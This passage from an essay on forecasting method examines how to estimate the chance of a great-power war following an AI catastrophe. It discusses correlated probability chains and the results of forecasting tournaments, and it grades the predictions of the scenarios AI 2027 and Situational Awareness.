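Small errors in the four numbers also multiply into a large one. If each number could be half or twice its stated value, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.0003 to 0.08, a more than 250-fold range. The figure of 0.005 is therefore useful mainly for seeing what would change it.

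### More than one way to the same war

Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the opposite error. Scenarios make people see an outcome that needs a series of likely steps as likelier than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reader could therefore overrate the one story they know about a war after a catastrophe and underrate all the others combined.

Suppose the 0.2 covers only governments that blame the wrong state. Add a 0.1 chance of a motive from fear of decline and a 0.1 chance of one from a dispute over banning AI, and keep the chance that restraint fails at 0.5. If capable states survive, the three routes lead to war with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

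1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

The probability of the whole chain then rises from 0.005 to about 0.009. It would rise less if the routes overlapped, for example if a government that feared decline was also the one most inclined to blame its rival. If the original 0.2 was meant to include every motive, adding routes would count some motives twice.

### When the links share a cause

Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if each one after the first is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. This is easy to get wrong when a single cause, such as an AI race, affects several steps. A race could make companies careless, give governments more reason to fear each other and make them less willing to talk.

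In the next table, the probability of an intense race is 50%. Averaged over the cases with and without one, each of the four conditions has the same probability as before.

| Condition | With a race | Without a race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Capable survivors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serious motive | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Failure of restraint | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
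| Whole chain | 0.0189 | 0.0003 | 0.0096 |

Multiplying the averages would still give 0.005, only about half the correct answer, because it ignores that a catastrophe is evidence of a race. In this example, nine out of ten catastrophes happen during a race, which raises the chance of a serious motive after a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.28. The war is also about 60 times as likely with a race as without one, so a forecaster would learn more from finding out whether there would be a race than from refining any single number.

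The statistician Nate Silver ran into this problem in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance of surviving each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, but the stages clearly had causes in common. A candidate popular enough to get through the first few was likely to get through the rest.

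One link can also make a later one less likely. A severe disaster might leave fewer governments able to fight, or might frighten them into a treaty, as in RAND's "Corked Bottle". If a catastrophe made governments so cautious that the chance of restraint failing fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of the original chain would be only 0.001.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The best-known forecasts of the first link predate the release of ChatGPT. They come from a tournament on threats to humanity, held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*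 (2023) reports that the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9 percent.

The median forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI was 12 percent among AI experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters. Replacing the 0.1 in the original chain with these numbers gives 0.006 and 0.001. Both are probably too low for the scenarios discussed here, because a disaster could ruin one great power without killing 800 million people. But the forecasts include disasters that would leave nobody alive to fight a war.

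People who gave high estimates of the danger from AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This may be because some people expect things to go badly in general, so it does not show that the dangers are connected. A pessimist who estimates all four links in the chain will apply the same pessimism to each.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than its subject does. In one survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, though nobody has shown how much smaller. The employee's reasons were that the experts already had well-considered views and that superforecasters are used to probabilities.

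The institute has since checked the forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer either the 12 percent estimate or the 2 percent one. Skill at predicting the next three years may also have little to do with skill at predicting 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the institute's plan to use questions that resolve by 2030, including some on deaths from nuclear weapons, to test whether forecasters who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over medium ones.

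Its newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, both from any source and directly from AI. If an AI-made plague killed 5 percent of humanity and set off a war that killed another 20 percent, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether AI had directly caused a disaster above that threshold. Other questions covered smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime, large democracies becoming authoritarian and governments restricting a model's release.

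Some recent estimates are far higher. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than 85 percent. But they surely overlap, since a cyberattack can also result from competition between companies. The study's threshold is also low, because a loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005. The experts' answers are therefore compatible with a much smaller chance of a disaster that could break a great power.

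### Forecasts of war

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) used a lower threshold of ten million deaths. Experts put the chance of such an event by 2045 at 5 percent, and superforecasters at 1 percent.

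Nobody seems to have published a forecast of great-power war conditional on an AI catastrophe. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) came close when it estimated the chances of various events that might precede an existential catastrophe. A commenter on one category wrote that it overlaps with the AI category and that they were "not sure whether AI-caused wars count there".

The missing forecast cannot be worked out from the others. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2 percent for AI by their 4 percent for nuclear weapons gives a little under 0.1 percent, but that would be the chance of two unrelated disasters, in either order and perhaps 50 years apart. The calculation assumes that an AI catastrophe has no effect on the chance of war, which is disputed.

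The nuclear forecasts allow a rough check on the invented chain, which gave a 5 percent chance of war after a catastrophe. A forecast of 5 percent by 2045 is about 0.25 percent a year, or 0.5 percent over two years. If the war in the chain had to begin within two years, the catastrophe would have multiplied the normal risk by about ten, or by about 50 using the superforecasters' forecast of 1 percent. The true multiple would be lower, because a conventional war between great powers is more likely than a nuclear one that kills ten million people. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe would only double the risk of war would put the chance of war in the two years afterwards nearer 1 percent than 5.

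Forecasters could answer the question more directly by estimating the chance of a great-power war within two years of an AI disaster that killed a million people, and the chance over the same two years without one. Such forecasts would be hard to score, since most would expire without a disaster to test them. Questions about smaller events would help, such as whether the United States or China would put its forces on higher alert within a month of an AI incident that killed 100 people.

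### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

Writing out the steps also exposes assumptions that a single probability hides. An author describing a Chinese attack on the United States after a plague has to decide who commands the missiles, what Beijing believes about the laboratory, and why nobody manages to explain the situation by telephone. Clymer had to invent a president who would not admit that the first strike was a mistake, and a critic can dispute that assumption more easily than a probability of 0.005.

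Detail can also make a forecast more useful. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Scenario writers make a similar trade-off when they name months and companies, but it is only worthwhile if somebody later checks those details against what happened.

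In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its scenario *AI 2027* had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take 20 months. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. On a test of programming ability, the best model's score by mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. The leading American companies were also closer together than expected, within about two months of each other instead of three to nine.

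In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may be due to the team dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was for a programming test on which the scenario had been too optimistic. The team also grades its own work, though it has published the February predictions and results in a spreadsheet for others to check.

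### Predicting what governments will do

A scenario can be right about technical progress and wrong about how states respond to it. *AI 2027*'s section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well in the August grading, but the next section, "China Wakes Up", did not. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and put great effort into acquiring chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard by now if that had happened. The section's technical forecast was much closer, predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones when the measured gap was about seven.

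The predicted events could just be late. If everything in the scenario is happening at 75 percent of the predicted speed, events it placed in July 2026 would be due around the end of the year. But governments do not have to move at the pace of the technology. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed in principle to warn each other about AI incidents, and *AI 2027* described nothing similar for that year.

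A second forecast has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He expected the American government to start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The scorecard finds that national security agencies are getting more involved but that no such project exists, and it leaves the prediction open because there is still time. Two cases are too few to show that forecasters are generally worse at politics than at technology, especially when one is undecided.

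The objection matters a great deal for a war after an AI catastrophe, because only the first of the four links depends mainly on what AI can do. The other three depend on which governments survive, what they want and whether they show restraint. A good record of predicting revenue or programming ability therefore supports at most the first estimate in the chain.

*AI 2027* makes some testable predictions about conflict. One is that China steals an American model in February 2027, which leads both countries to move forces around Taiwan. If events moved at 75 percent of the predicted speed, that would happen around September 2027. If such a theft took place and neither country moved its forces, *AI 2027* would have been right about the theft but wrong about the military response.
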